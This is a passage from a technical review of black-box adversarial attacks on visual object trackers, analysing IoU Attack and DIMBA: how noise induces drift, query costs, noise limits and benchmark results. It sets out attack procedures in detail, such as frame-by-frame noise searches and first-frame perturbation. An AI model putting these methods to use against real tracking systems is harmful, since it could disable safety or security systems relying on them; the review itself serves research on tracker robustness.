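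Yin and colleagues are unclear about which boxes they compare to measure accuracy. Their text describes accuracy as the overlap between perturbed and predicted boxes, but the explanation of their formula refers to the ground truth. An attacker who needed the true box in every frame would have to draw the boxes by hand on a recorded video, which is possible but assumes much more than access to the tracker's output.

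### How errors build up

A tracker's errors can add up as drift, whereas a classifier normally treats each image separately, so a wrong label on one image doesn't affect the next.

The size of the search region determines how much drift a tracker can tolerate. Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues (2016), in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking*, give the rule for SiamFC, an early Siamese tracker that uses the same crop sizes as SiamRPN++. For a box of width w and height h, it works like this:

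1. Add a margin of p = (w + h)/4 on every side. For the 80-by-60-pixel target, p is 35, and the padded box measures 150 by 130 pixels.
2. Take a square of the same area. Its side is √(150 × 130), or about 140 pixels. This is the part of the frame that becomes the 127-pixel template crop.
3. Make the search region larger in the ratio of the two crop sizes, 255 to 127. It comes to about 280 pixels on each side.

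The search region therefore extends about 140 pixels from its centre in each direction. Suppose that an attack makes the box drift 10 pixels further sideways in every frame, while the target stays still and the box keeps its size. The box stops overlapping the target at the eighth frame. At the fourteenth frame the error is 140 pixels, and the target's centre is just inside a search region drawn around the box. The centre is outside the region at the fifteenth frame, which is half a second into the attack at 30 frames a second, and the whole target is outside by the nineteenth.

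Between the eighth and fourteenth frames, IoU is 0, but the tracker could still find the target. An attacker who watched only IoU would not know whether it was safe to stop. The centre distance would show how much further the box had to move.

The target leaves the search region sooner if the attack also shrinks the box. Halving the box's width and height reduces the search region to about 140 pixels across, and the same drift then puts the target's centre outside it at the eighth frame. Like the Cooling-Shrinking Attack, the attack by Nakka and Salzmann shrinks the box on purpose, because a smaller box makes the tracker easier to divert. SiamFC is partly protected because it searches only a few slightly different sizes in each frame and damps any change in size.

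The figure of 10 pixels per frame is only an illustration, but attacks can produce steady drift. Nakka and Salzmann tried to push boxes 3 pixels horizontally and 3 pixels vertically in every frame. At that rate, the target in the example would leave the search region at the 47th frame. Averaged over four benchmarks, the attacked box stayed within 20 pixels of the planned path in 62.7 per cent of frames for SiamRPN++ with the smaller backbone, and in 33.5 to 53.6 per cent for three other trackers. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer a tracker's drift, but not that an attacker who sees only boxes can do so, because they computed the noise using the gradients of a different SiamRPN++ model.

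### How a tracker recovers

As long as the target is inside the search region, the tracker may need only one clean frame to recover. A Siamese tracker still has its template from the first frame and can match it again. If the attack in the example stopped at the tenth frame, the box would be 100 pixels off, but the tracker could still find the target. By the twentieth frame, the target would be outside the search region, and a plain Siamese tracker would recover only if the target or the box happened to move enough to bring the target back inside it.

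Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, say that attacks designed for single images do poorly on video partly because a tracker can recover in this way, relocating the target after a few frames. An earlier result is consistent with this. When Jia and colleagues added a universal pattern designed to fool image classifiers to every frame, the success score of SiamRPN++ fell by only 2.7 points, compared with 19.6 for IoU Attack. The pattern came from a different kind of model, though, so poor transfer could explain much of the gap.

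The bell-shaped weighting of candidates, also called a motion prior, at first protects the tracker against large jumps. Nakka and Salzmann tested this with noise designed to move the box by different distances on the tracker's 25-by-25 grid of candidate positions. Noise designed for a 4-cell shift cut the precision of SiamRPN++ with the smaller backbone from 0.862 to 0.272, while noise designed for a 10-cell shift cut it only to 0.427. They attribute the smaller drop to the motion prior.

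Once the box has drifted, however, the weighting is centred on the wrong place. A target near the edge of the search region then needs a much better match than something close to the box to be selected. An attacker has reason to move the box gradually, because the weighting penalises small steps only slightly and later makes recovery harder.

Bertinetto and colleagues kept SiamFC's template fixed after the first frame because simple ways of updating it brought little improvement. If an attacker perturbs the first frame, the tracker therefore compares every later frame, however clean, with a perturbed picture of the target. DIMBA attacks trackers this way.

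### When a tracker learns the wrong object

Trackers that update their model have a further weakness. DiMP uses its own predictions to label the target in the frames it learns from. Once the box drifts onto the background, the tracker may learn the background as the target. It may then select the wrong object even when the right one is in full view.

Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that updating trackers are therefore easier to attack than Siamese ones, so they left updating trackers out of their experiments. The results of IoU Attack only partly support this claim. The table gives the percentage by which each tracker's score fell on OTB100 and on VOT2018-LT, a set of 35 long videos averaging 4,200 frames each. The F-score combines precision and recall and suits videos in which the target sometimes disappears.

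| Tracker | Behaviour during the video | Fall in success, OTB100 | Fall in F-score, VOT2018-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | Keeps its template fixed | 28.2% | 27.5% |
| DiMP | Updates its model | 11.8% | 27.3% |
| LTMU | Updates its model and searches again after losing the target | 23.1% | 14.8% |

On OTB100, DiMP's score drops less than half as much as SiamRPN++'s, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues expected. DiMP loses this advantage on the long videos, as we would expect if its updates gradually train it on the wrong object. LTMU's score drops the least on the long videos, where re-detection has time to help. These results are suggestive at best, because there are only three trackers, they differ in much more than their update rules, and each benchmark uses a different score.

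Nakka and Salzmann found a similar pattern with their precomputed noise, which lowered DiMP's precision by 1 per cent on OTB100 and by 26 per cent on LaSOT. They conclude that once a tracker drifts, its updates corrupt the model, most noticeably in long videos. But Ocean-online, which also updates, lost half its precision on OTB100, so updating doesn't reliably protect a tracker on shorter videos. Long videos also leave more frames for any tracker to get wrong after it loses the target. Attacking DiMP with its updates switched off would show how much of the damage the updates cause.

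### Cost per frame and per video

A perturbation for a photograph only has to work on that photograph. In a video, the target moves, turns and changes size, and the tracker crops a different part of the scene in each frame. The attacker can search for new noise in every frame, as IoU Attack does, starting from the previous frame's noise. Perturbing only the first frame avoids this repeated search, but the noise then has to mislead the tracker in every frame that follows.

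A third option is to find one pattern that works on any video. Chen and colleagues thought that general noise, like that used against classifiers, couldn't be prepared for trackers because the attacker doesn't know in advance what sort of object the tracker will follow. Nakka and Salzmann later came close by computing a single pattern on SiamRPN++ and adding it to every search region in every video. On OTB100, it lowered the success score of a different tracker, SiamBAN, from 0.692 to 0.198, with no queries to SiamBAN. Unlike an attacker who relies on queries, they needed a similar tracker of their own and videos to train on.

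Query counts for these attacks are reported in different units. For IoU Attack, a query is one run of the tracker on one frame, and Jia and colleagues report averages of 21.2 per frame for SiamRPN++, 31.4 for DiMP and 54.2 for LTMU. The SiamRPN++ figure is consistent with an independent timing by Nakka and Salzmann, in which IoU Attack slowed the version with the smaller backbone from 94 to 4.5 frames a second, a factor of 21. At the reported rates, attacking a video of 479 frames, the average length in the NFS30 benchmark, would take about 10,000 queries for SiamRPN++ and 26,000 for LTMU. These counts assume that the attacker can return the tracker to its earlier state before each query.

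A query means something different when the attacker changes only the first frame, because measuring a candidate's damage requires running the tracker through the rest of the video. Yin and colleagues give the complexity of IoU Attack as O(KNL), for K rounds with N candidates on each of L frames, and that of DIMBA as O(KN + C), where C is a constant. DIMBA's complexity is independent of video length only if one whole run counts as one query. Counted in frames, it is O((KN + C)L), which also grows with video length.

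We can't tell from their measured averages which unit they used, because they do not define it. For SiamRPN++ on OTB100, they report 43,295 queries for DIMBA and 81,460 for IoU Attack. On LaSOT the numbers are 186,285 and 228,570, and on VOT2018 DIMBA needs slightly more than IoU Attack (98,792 against 96,890). DIMBA's count is 4.3 times as high on LaSOT as on OTB100, which is hard to explain if the number of queries doesn't depend on video length. Either the count includes individual frames or long videos need many more candidates.

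### Is "decision-based" the right name?

Jia and colleagues call their attack decision-based, and Yin and colleagues describe the boxes as hard-label predictions. "Decision-based" is correct by the original definition. Brendel and colleagues introduced the term for attacks that rely only on a model's final decision, such as a classifier's top label or the sentence that a speech recogniser transcribes. The sentence counts as a decision even though it is far more detailed than a label and an attacker could grade it by counting wrong words. The definition excludes access to probabilities and other internal scores, and a box contains none. The term also fits the argument that such attacks are realistic, since a tracker has to output a box to be useful.

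The term "hard-label" is misleading for a tracker because a box carries far more information than the single bit of a right-or-wrong label. In a search region of 280 by 280 pixels, the centre of a box, to the nearest pixel, can have 78,400 values, or about 16 bits, before counting width and height. Much of that information is useless to the attacker, but the amount of overlap is useful, because an attacker can minimise it much as a score-based attacker minimises the confidence of the correct class. The equivalent of a hard label would be an output that showed only whether the tracker still had the target.

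"Decision-based" accurately describes the attacker's access, but the attack is closer in difficulty to a score-based one, at least while the boxes overlap. The setting isn't fully score-based, because a confidence score can also change when the box doesn't move or after the overlap has reached zero.

IoU Attack uses 21 queries per frame and recent classifier experiments use 10,000 per image, but this difference does not show that trackers are hundreds of times easier to fool. The tracker attack gets graded answers, stops at its own threshold and may use a different amount of noise. Its total over a 479-frame video is also about 10,000 queries. Comparisons between two tracker attacks need the same victim, failure threshold, noise limit and unit for counting queries. Under those conditions, researchers could measure how many queries graded feedback saves by running Boundary Attack or Sign-OPT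 on a tracker with a pass-or-fail rule and comparing the result with an attack that uses the IoU itself.

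## IoU Attack, a frame-by-frame search for noise

IoU Attack tries noise patterns on a frame and keeps the ones that most reduce the overlap between the tracker's predicted box and the box it predicts on the clean frame. Jia and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. The attack searches for harmful noise one frame at a time, starting each search from the noise it found in the previous frame.

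### The search on one frame

Many different images differ from a clean frame by the same total amount of noise. They look about equally noisy, but some disturb the tracker far more than others. The attack looks for a harmful one at a low noise level, adds a little more noise, and looks again. On each frame it goes through these steps:

1. Run the tracker on the clean frame I₀ and keep its box as the reference.
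2. Add strong uniform noise to the frame. On this heavy-noise image, H, the tracker's box overlaps little with the reference. H is too noisy to use as an attack, but it gives a direction in which the overlap tends to fall.
3. From the current image I_k, draw random noise patterns η and keep n of them that leave the distance to the clean frame unchanged, so that d(I₀, I_k + η) = d(I₀, I_k).
4. Query the tracker once on each of the n candidates and keep the one with the lowest IoU score.
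5. Move from that candidate a short way towards H:

   I_{k+1} = (I_k + η) + ε · ψ(H, I_k + η)

Here ψ is the direction towards the heavy-noise image and ε is the step length. The attack adjusts ε by trial and error until the score falls.
6. The attack repeats steps 3 to 5 until the score drops below a preset threshold or the noise reaches its limit.

Boundary Attack also combines a sideways step with a straight one, but it starts from an image altered enough to be misclassified and moves toward the clean one. IoU Attack can start at the clean frame and move away from it because it needs only a small shift in the tracker's predicted box.

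Step 3 can't run exactly as written. In the first round, the current image is the clean frame, so its distance is zero and any noise would increase it. In later rounds, a random pattern would almost never preserve the distance exactly. A working program has to take a first step away from the clean frame and then rescale each candidate to the right distance.

In an example from Jia and colleagues, the score falls from 0.962 to 0.847 and then to 0.731. They also compare the direction of the noise from one image to the next and report cosines of 0.735 and 0.951 (turns of about 43 and 18 degrees). They conclude that the noise builds up steadily, which keeps the number of queries low. Some of that steadiness comes from the method itself, since step 5 always pulls towards the same heavy-noise image.

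The sideways step uses its queries less efficiently than a gradient estimate would, because it keeps the best candidate and ignores the other scores. With ten candidates and an IoU that changes smoothly, picking the best one makes on average about half the progress of combining all ten, each weighted by how much it changed the score. But picking the best candidate also works when the box jumps instead of moving smoothly, and the attacker has already seen the box that candidate produces.

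### How the attack scores a candidate

The score combines two overlaps. Write B_t for the clean box on the current frame, B_{t−1} for the clean box on the previous frame, and B^j for the box the tracker returns on candidate j. Then

S_spatial = area(B_t ∩ B^j) / area(B_t ∪ B^j)

S_temporal = area(B_{t−1} ∩ B^j) / area(B_{t−1} ∪ B^j)

S_IoU = λ · S_spatial + (1 − λ) · S_temporal

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The spatial score measures how far the noise has moved the box within the frame. Trackers rely on smooth motion, where a target's box normally overlaps heavily with its box one frame earlier. Jia and colleagues added the temporal score to break that continuity too.

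The paper doesn't give its value of λ, so this example uses 0.5. The target is 80 by 60 pixels and has moved 4 pixels to the right since the last frame. One candidate puts the box 20 pixels ahead of the clean box, to the right, and another puts it 20 pixels behind, to the left. Both have a spatial score of 0.60. The box ahead is 24 pixels from the previous clean box and has a temporal score of 0.54, while the box behind is 16 pixels from it and has a temporal score of 0.67. The combined scores are 0.57 and 0.63, so the attack chooses the box ahead, which has the lower score.

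The strength of this preference depends on how fast the target moves:

| Target's movement since the last frame | Score of a box 20 pixels ahead | Score of a box 20 pixels behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 pixels | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 20 pixels | 0.47 | 0.80 |

For a stationary target, the temporal score equals the spatial score, so it adds no information. When the target moves 20 pixels per frame, the box behind it is exactly where the clean box was one frame earlier, and the temporal term penalises that box heavily because it has not moved.

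A box ahead of the target isn't obviously more damaging than one behind it. A target moving 4 pixels per frame will catch up with a stationary box ahead of it after five frames, but will keep moving away from one behind it. A very fast target can also make the attack appear to succeed without any noise. If the target moves 80 pixels or more between frames, the clean box has a temporal score of 0 and a combined score of 0.5, so the frame would count as a success with any threshold above 0.5.

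### Where the clean boxes come from

The formulas need a clean box for the current frame and one for the previous frame. The paper does not specify whether these boxes come from a separate clean run or from the attacked tracker.

The best available evidence on the official code comes from *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024), which ran it on several trackers. The study describes the temporal reference as the last frame's box in the tracking loop, and the spatial reference as the prediction on the image the search starts from. This suggests that the attack uses only the tracker under attack and makes no separate clean run.

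If so, the reference drifts with the tracker. Once the box is 100 pixels to the right of the target, noise that moves it back to the target may lower the score just as much as noise that moves it further away. A separate clean run would avoid this, but the attacker would need a second tracker or a second pass through the video.

### How much noise the attack may add

Jia and colleagues call the noise imperceptible but give no value for its limit. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues report that the original setting is 10,000 and describe it as a limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. This can hardly be right, because even a small frame of 320 by 240 pixels has 230,400 colour values, and a total change of 10,000 would average less than a twentieth of a grey level per value. The limit is much more likely to be on the L2 norm, since Jia and colleagues plot EAO against the L2 norm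 of the noise, with values up to about 6,000.

On that reading, the limit allows a typical change of about 6 grey levels per colour value on a 1280 by 720 pixel frame, and about 21 on a 320 by 240 frame. The attacker can therefore make the noise much more visible on small frames than on large ones, so results from benchmarks with different frame sizes don't come from equally faint attacks.

The attack also adds much of its noise where it can have no effect, because it perturbs the whole frame while a Siamese tracker processes only the search region. For the 80-by-60-pixel target, that region is about 280 pixels square, or 8.5 per cent of a 1280-by-720 frame. If the noise is spread evenly, an attacker could confine it to the search region and get the same effect on the tracker with less than a third of the L2 norm.

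Noise carried over from the previous frame also complicates the limit. Before searching frame t, the attack adds α · P_{t−1}, where P_{t−1} is the noise it learned on the previous frame and α is a weight. The pseudocode then sets I₀ to the result and measures the learned noise P_t from there, so P_t, read literally, contains only the noise added in this frame. If the limit applies to P_t, it doesn't cover the carried-over noise, and the total could reach 1 + α times the limit.

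On this reading, the attack also passes on only the newest noise each time, which fits poorly with the paper's text, where the learned noise carries over to "the next few frames". The pseudocode may be imprecise. Neither the paper nor the description by Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues makes clear whether the limit includes the carried-over noise.

They add that, in the original setting, nothing limits how many steps the attack may take towards the heavy-noise image, so it stops only when the score falls low enough or the noise reaches its limit. On some videos the search was still running after 48 hours, but after a restart from a different random pattern it moved on to the next video in under two hours. The particular random draw can apparently have a large effect on how long the search takes, even though Jia and colleagues found that the type of starting noise makes little difference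 to the damage.

### Results on three trackers

Jia and colleagues chose one tracker of each kind: SiamRPN++, which keeps its template fixed; DiMP, which updates its model; and the long-term tracker LTMU. All three are old by now, with SiamRPN++ and DiMP dating from 2019 conferences and LTMU from a 2020 one, according to the slides of the talk *鲁棒视觉目标跟踪的深度攻击问题研究* (马, 2022). The table shows the trackers' scores without an attack, with random noise at the same level, and under IoU Attack.

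| Benchmark and score | Tracker | No attack | Random noise | IoU Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT2018, EAO | SiamRPN++ | 0.413 | 0.301 | 0.129 |
| | DiMP | 0.427 | 0.363 | 0.248 |
| | LTMU | 0.195 | 0.178 | 0.120 |
| OTB100, success | SiamRPN++ | 0.695 | 0.631 | 0.499 |
| | DiMP | 0.671 | 0.659 | 0.592 |
| | LTMU | 0.672 | 0.622 | 0.517 |
| VOT2018-LT, F-score | SiamRPN++ | 0.625 | 0.553 | 0.453 |
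| | DiMP | 0.609 | 0.555 | 0.443 |
| | LTMU | 0.691 | 0.657 | 0.589 |

SiamRPN++ loses the most on all three benchmarks, though DiMP loses almost as much on the long videos. On the NFS30 benchmark, however, LTMU loses the most. Its success score falls from 0.631 to 0.462, while SiamRPN++'s falls from 0.509 to 0.394.

On the 60 videos of VOT2018, the attack raises the number of times SiamRPN++ loses its target from 51 to 250. The accuracy of its boxes between failures falls only slightly, from 0.602 to 0.568. DiMP fails less often (85 times, up from 31) but loses more accuracy, from 0.574 to 0.507. This may be because DiMP finds the target's centre with one component and fits the box with another, so noise can spoil the fit without moving the centre much.

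IoU Attack used an average of 54.2 queries per frame on LTMU, compared with 31.4 on DiMP and 21.2 on SiamRPN++, but LTMU still lost the smallest share of its score on the long videos. According to 马, LTMU consists of a local tracker, a verifier that learns during the video, a re-detector based on an earlier Siamese tracker, and the meta-updater. Noise that misleads one of these parts may not mislead the next, which could explain the extra queries.

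Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues later used the official code to attack DiMP on another benchmark, GOT-10k, whose test set has 180 videos. The average overlap fell from 0.602 to 0.549, a loss of 8.8 per cent. The loss of success on OTB100 was somewhat larger, at 11.8 per cent, but the two results are close enough to suggest that the original one for DiMP wasn't a fluke. In the same tests, two older trackers related to SiamRPN++, SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN, lost 10.3 and 17.7 per cent of their average overlap, respectively.

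### How much of the damage random noise does

Any noise makes tracking harder, so the drop from the unattacked score overstates the effect of the search. The random-noise column shows the effect of noise of the same level without a search. For SiamRPN++ on VOT2018, random noise lowers EAO by 0.112 and the attack lowers it by 0.284, so random noise alone accounts for 39 per cent of the drop. The share is 36 per cent for DiMP and 23 per cent for LTMU.

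These shares vary between benchmarks. LTMU's share is 5 per cent on VOT2016 but 51 per cent on VOT2019, probably because its EAO starts so low that small changes shift the ratio a lot. Across all six benchmarks and three trackers, 12 of the 18 shares lie between 31 and 42 per cent, so random noise usually does about a third of the damage.

The attack compares better with random noise if we count failures instead of EAO. Random noise raises the failures of SiamRPN++ on VOT2018 from 51 to 78, which is 14 per cent of the increase that the attack causes. The shares for DiMP and LTMU are 22 and 17 per cent. Random noise has a larger share of the drop in EAO because EAO falls fastest with the first few failures. For SiamRPN++, the 27 extra failures under random noise lower EAO by about 0.004 each, while the 172 further failures under the attack lower it by about 0.001 each.

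Jia and colleagues found that random noise increases the number of failures for every tracker on all three VOT benchmarks. They say that random noise of the same level as the attack's cannot make the trackers drift in three example videos, but this does not hold in general. The attack consistently does much more damage than random noise, so the search clearly helps.

The comparison with random noise is less clear because the attack gets more tries. As the paper describes it, the control adds random noise to the video, while the attack tries about 21 images per frame on SiamRPN++ and keeps a harmful one. A stronger control would draw 21 random patterns of the same size for each frame and use the most harmful one. Comparing the attack with that control would show how much the step-by-step search adds beyond having many tries. If the carried-over noise doesn't count towards the attack's limit,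 the random noise may also have been weaker than the attack's total noise.

The results also depend heavily on the strength of the noise. Yan and colleagues tested SiamRPN++ with random noise at fixed strengths as a comparison for their own white-box attack. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, cut the tracker's EAO on VOT2018 to 0.117 at the lower of two settings and 0.084 at the higher. Gaussian noise cut it to 0.170 and 0.108. Three of these four values are lower than the 0.129 that IoU Attack reached with a search, but Yan and colleagues point out that such random noise is far more visible than their own perturbations. An EAO of 0.129 is therefore impressive only if IoU Attack's noise was faint, and Jia and colleagues don't report the average size of the noise in their main experiments.

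### What the temporal score and carried-over noise add

A frame-by-frame search for noise that moves the box would work without using the previous frame. Jia and colleagues added the temporal score and the carried-over noise specifically for video, and tested each by switching it off. The table shows the resulting EAO; a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Tracker | Benchmark | Without temporal score | Without carried-over noise | Full attack |
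|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | VOT2018 | 0.149 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| | VOT2016 | 0.189 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| DiMP | VOT2018 | 0.257 | 0.261 | 0.248 |
| | VOT2016 | 0.275 | 0.295 | 0.256 |
| LTMU | VOT2018 | 0.147 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| | VOT2016 | 0.184 | 0.189 | 0.170 |

The full attack is the strongest in every row, but the separate gains are small, between 0.005 and 0.039. Most of the damage to SiamRPN++ on VOT2018 comes from the search within each frame, while the temporal score contributes 7 per cent and the carried-over noise 2 per cent.

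On VOT2018, the temporal score adds 0.027 to LTMU's EAO loss and the carried-over noise adds 0.030, both larger amounts than for the other two trackers. The full attack lowers LTMU's EAO by only 0.075, so each addition accounts for more than a third of the loss.

The smallest differences may be due to chance, because the search relies on random draws and the paper reports a single value for each setting, with no repeated runs to show how much the EAO varies. The paper also doesn't test the attack with both the temporal score and the carried-over noise removed. Each could partly make up for the loss of the other, in which case removing both would weaken the attack by more than the two separate losses combined.

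Starting the search from noise that worked one frame earlier may also reduce the number of queries it needs to reach its threshold, even if the final damage is the same. EAO doesn't measure this benefit, and Jia and colleagues give query counts only for the full attack, so their results can't show whether it exists. It probably depends on how the target moves, because the noise stays at the same place in the frame while the target moves.

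### Comparison with white-box and transferred attacks

On OTB100, IoU Attack lowers the success score of SiamRPN++ by 19.6 points. Jia and colleagues compare this with drops of 37.2 points for the Cooling-Shrinking Attack, a white-box method that uses the victim's gradients in training, and 6.6 points for SPARK when the attacker computes the noise on a different tracker. IoU Attack's drop is little more than half that of the white-box attack, though Jia and colleagues describe their method as "slightly worse". 马 concludes that white-box attacks are more aggressive than black-box ones.

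The 37.2-point drop matches the result Yan and colleagues published for perturbing the template and the search regions together. Perturbing only the search regions caused a drop of 34.7 points, and perturbing only the template caused a drop of 16.9. IoU Attack thus did slightly more damage than the white-box attack on the template alone, but it had to perturb every frame, while the template attack changed the target's image once at the start of the video.

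None of these comparisons controls for the amount of noise. Yan and colleagues trained their noise generator with a penalty on the size of the perturbation, whereas IoU Attack works up to a fixed limit. The comparison with SPARK is probably the most unequal, because Guo and colleagues designed it to keep the perturbation as small as possible. In their white-box tests, it changed each colour value by only about one grey level on average. If the limit of 10,000 is an L2 norm, IoU Attack may typically change each value by six grey levels on a large frame and by more on a small one. Part of IoU Attack's 13-point lead over the transferred attack could come from the extra noise, and part from its ability to query the victim.

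## DIMBA, an attack on the frame that starts the tracker

DIMBA, short for Discretely Masked Black-Box Attack, changes only the first frame, which the tracker uses as its reference for the target. IoU Attack instead searches for new noise on every frame. Both use only the boxes the tracker outputs. Yin and colleagues published DIMBA online in *Machine Learning* in October 2022. An earlier preprint has different settings, which affect the results.

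### Why one frame can spoil a whole video

A Siamese tracker compares the template z with each search region x by computing φ(z) ∗ φ(x) + b. If noise turns the template into z*, the result changes by

(φ(z*) − φ(z)) ∗ φ(x)

The first factor is the same in every frame, even if the later frames are clean. The effect also depends on x, so noise that moves the box in one frame may not move it in the next.

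DiMP and its successor PrDiMP, which update their classifier during tracking, first train it on augmented copies of the first frame, so noise in that frame gets into every copy. The noise should have less influence as the tracker adds clean frames to its training set, unless the box has already drifted.

The white-box attack by Chen and colleagues gives an idea of how much damage a single frame can do. It simulates tracking inside the first frame, so it needs no later frames, and optimises the noise over at most 100 gradient steps. One part of its objective lowers the scores of the 45 best candidate boxes and raises those of candidates ranked 90 to 135. The other part pushes φ(z*) as far as possible from φ(z), in any direction. On OTB100, the first part alone cut the success score of SiamRPN++ from 69.6 to 29.1 per cent, and the second alone cut it to 27.7. Distorting the template's features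 is apparently enough to disrupt tracking, without choosing which candidates should score highest. The full attack, which combines both parts and adds weights to each, lowered the score to 25.2.

The damage lasts through long videos. On LaSOT, the attack cut SiamRPN++'s success from 49.6 to 14.9 per cent, while random noise in the same place cut it only to 48.5.

DIMBA uses trial and error because an attacker who sees only boxes can't compute either part of this objective. It finds noise strong enough to make the tracker fail, removes the noise from places where it has little effect, and shrinks what is left.

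### Scoring a first frame

To measure the damage from a candidate first frame, the attack runs the tracker on the video and computes an accuracy A and a robustness R:

A = (1/N) Σ γ^(i/L) · IoU_i

R = Σ γ^(i/L) · fail_i

N is the number of frames, and fail_i is 1 if the boxes in frame i do not overlap and 0 otherwise. The discount γ is 0.9, and L is the number of frames in an interval, based on the frame rate. All frames in an interval have the same weight. Yin and colleagues print R as a sum over the frames that still overlap, but they treat it as a measure of failure in their text and most of their later formulas, so the version above counts failures.

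The discount makes early frames count most. If L is 30 and the video runs at 30 frames a second, a failure after 10 seconds counts about a third as much as one at the start, and the first 22 seconds of a long video carry 90 per cent of the total weight. Noise that still works after a minute therefore scores only slightly better in the search than noise that has stopped working by then.

### Stage one: heavy noise

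DIMBA builds its first candidates differently in the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, the texture generator takes first frames from other videos in the dataset and uses a standard saliency method to keep the parts that stand out visually. The journal version crops patches the size of the target's box from other videos and adds them to the area around the target. Both methods use structure from real images, which may confuse a tracker more than random speckle does.

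The momentum generator builds noise up gradually:

1. Add each of C random noise patterns to the current first frame, and run the tracker on the video once for each.
2. Score each result with ι · A*/A + (1 − ι) · (R + 1)/(R* + 1), where the starred values come from the noisy video and ι is 0.4. The clean video scores 1, and lower scores mean more damage.
3. Take the best pattern and add half of the previous direction to it. This is the momentum, which keeps the search from changing course completely at each step.
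4. Move every colour value up or down by ε/k, according to the sign of the combined direction. Save the result as a candidate and repeat.

In the preprint, C is 15, the noise limit ε is 64 grey levels and k is 128, so each step changes every value by half a grey level.

The first few failures strongly affect the score in step 2. If the tracker never fails on the clean video, ten failed frames near the start cut the second term from 0.6 to about 0.05. After that, only the accuracy term distinguishes a short loss of the target from a long one.

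### Stage two: clearing unimportant patches

Noise in a corner of the frame usually disrupts the tracker less than noise near the target. DIMBA divides the noise into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and clears the least useful ones, one at a time. It chooses them with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. One part of the network, the actor, picks the next patch to clear, and the other, the critic, estimates future reward.

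The reward depends on how much damage remains after each removal. Clearing stops if the accuracy rises above 1.5 times its full-noise value, if R falls below 0.4 times its full-noise value, or if the actor picks a patch it has already cleared. These limits are loose, since the noise can lose more than half of its effect on R without crossing them.

Yin and colleagues tested this stage by switching it off. With the stage on, the attack on PrDiMP50 (PrDiMP with a ResNet-50 backbone) needed fewer queries to reach a given noise size. It also lowered the average IoU in frames where the tracker still had the target. For the journal version, they ran the test on SiamRPN++, DaSiamRPN and ADNet, and also compared the learned choice of patches to clear with a random choice. The learned choice mostly did better. They present these results as curves and give no average gain.

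Random clearing is a weak comparison if the grid covers the whole frame, as it seems to in the preprint. For an 80-by-60-pixel target in a 640-by-480-pixel frame, a Siamese tracker's template crop is about 140 pixels square and touches at most 30 of the 256 patches. Noise in the other 226 never reaches the template, and an attacker could clear nearly all of them by keeping the noise close to the target's box. The network might beat random clearing by learning only this rule. Comparing it with random clearing near the target would show whether it learns anything else.

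### Stage three: shrinking the noise with Sign-OPT

The last stage uses Sign-OPT, with a threshold on the damage score in place of a classifier's decision boundary. For a first frame v₀ and a noise direction φ, the distance to minimise is

g(φ) = min { λ > 0 : D(v₀ + λφ/‖φ‖) ≤ κ }

where

D = w · A(λ)/A(heavy) + (1 − w) · R(heavy)/R(λ)

A(heavy) and R(heavy) come from the noise left after stage two, while A(λ) and R(λ) come from noise of size λ in direction φ. D equals 1 for the heavy noise and rises as the damage decreases. g is the smallest size of noise in direction φ that keeps the damage above a set level.

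That level is lower than it seems. The limits from stage two appear to set κ. If κ is the value of D when both limits are exactly reached, the journal version's weight of w = 0.5 gives κ = 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5/0.4 = 2. At that value, noise with the same accuracy as the heavy noise but only a third of its R would still pass.

The attack finds g by binary search and estimates how it changes from K random directions u_k:

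ĝ = (1/K) Σ sign(g(φ + ρu_k) − g(φ)) u_k

It then updates φ to φ − αĝ, where ρ and α are small step sizes. The Sign-OPT shortcut finds each sign with one test at the old distance. That test requires running the tracker on the video again, whereas a classifier would only need to process a single image. Yin and colleagues use 100 random directions per estimate and 60 updates for each of the 20 best candidates.

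Clearing patches could help this stage by reducing the number of colour values to search. If half the values remain, the same 100 directions give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 1.4 times as large. This helps only if the random directions stay inside the remaining patches. The published algorithm draws them from an ordinary Gaussian distribution with no mention of the mask, so as written, stage three can put noise back where stage two removed it.

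Binary search also relies on more noise doing more damage. That is not always true of a tracker, because a small change in an early box can alter all the later boxes.

### How much noise DIMBA adds

The preprint's limit of 64 grey levels is a quarter of the full range and would usually be easy to see. Yin and colleagues varied the limit on PrDiMP50, using OTB100:

| Noise in the first frame | Success | Precision |
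|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | 0.898 |
| Random | 0.663 | 0.871 |
| Up to 16 grey levels | 0.587 | 0.833 |
| Up to 32 | 0.551 | 0.810 |
| Up to 48 | 0.498 | 0.700 |
| Up to 64 | 0.511 | 0.763 |
| SSIM of 0.92 | 0.522 | 0.821 |
| SSIM of 0.84 | 0.445 | 0.809 |
| SSIM of 0.76 | 0.453 | 0.813 |

Raising the noise limit generally increases the damage up to 48, but the tracker does slightly better at 64 than at 48. With a limit of 16, which Chen and colleagues used, success falls by 10.8 points.

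In their main comparison on OTB100, however, Yin and colleagues report a success of 44.52 per cent and a precision of 69.96 per cent for PrDiMP50 under DIMBA. In the noise experiment, that success appears in the row with an SSIM of 0.84 and that precision in the row with a limit of 48, so the main result seems to combine the lowest success and the lowest precision from two different settings. Both figures are lower than those under IoU Attack (46.54 and 70.88), but no single setting in the noise experiment beats IoU Attack on both measures.

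A bigger problem is that the journal version lowers the noise limit from 64 to 8 but repeats the preprint's percentages to the last digit, both for DIMBA's lead over IoU Attack on VOT2018 and for its damage on two other benchmarks. Cutting the permitted noise to an eighth should have changed at least some of these percentages. We can't tell which limit was used for the main results, and if it was 64, the noise was clearly visible. The journal version also says that the limit of 8 follows the one-shot attack, although Chen and colleagues used 16.

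### Results on OTB100

Each table cell gives success, then precision, in per cent. SiamRPN++ appears with two backbone networks, ResNet-50 (R) and the smaller MobileNetV2 (M). ADNet moves its box by a series of actions learned through reinforcement learning, and TrTr is an early transformer tracker.

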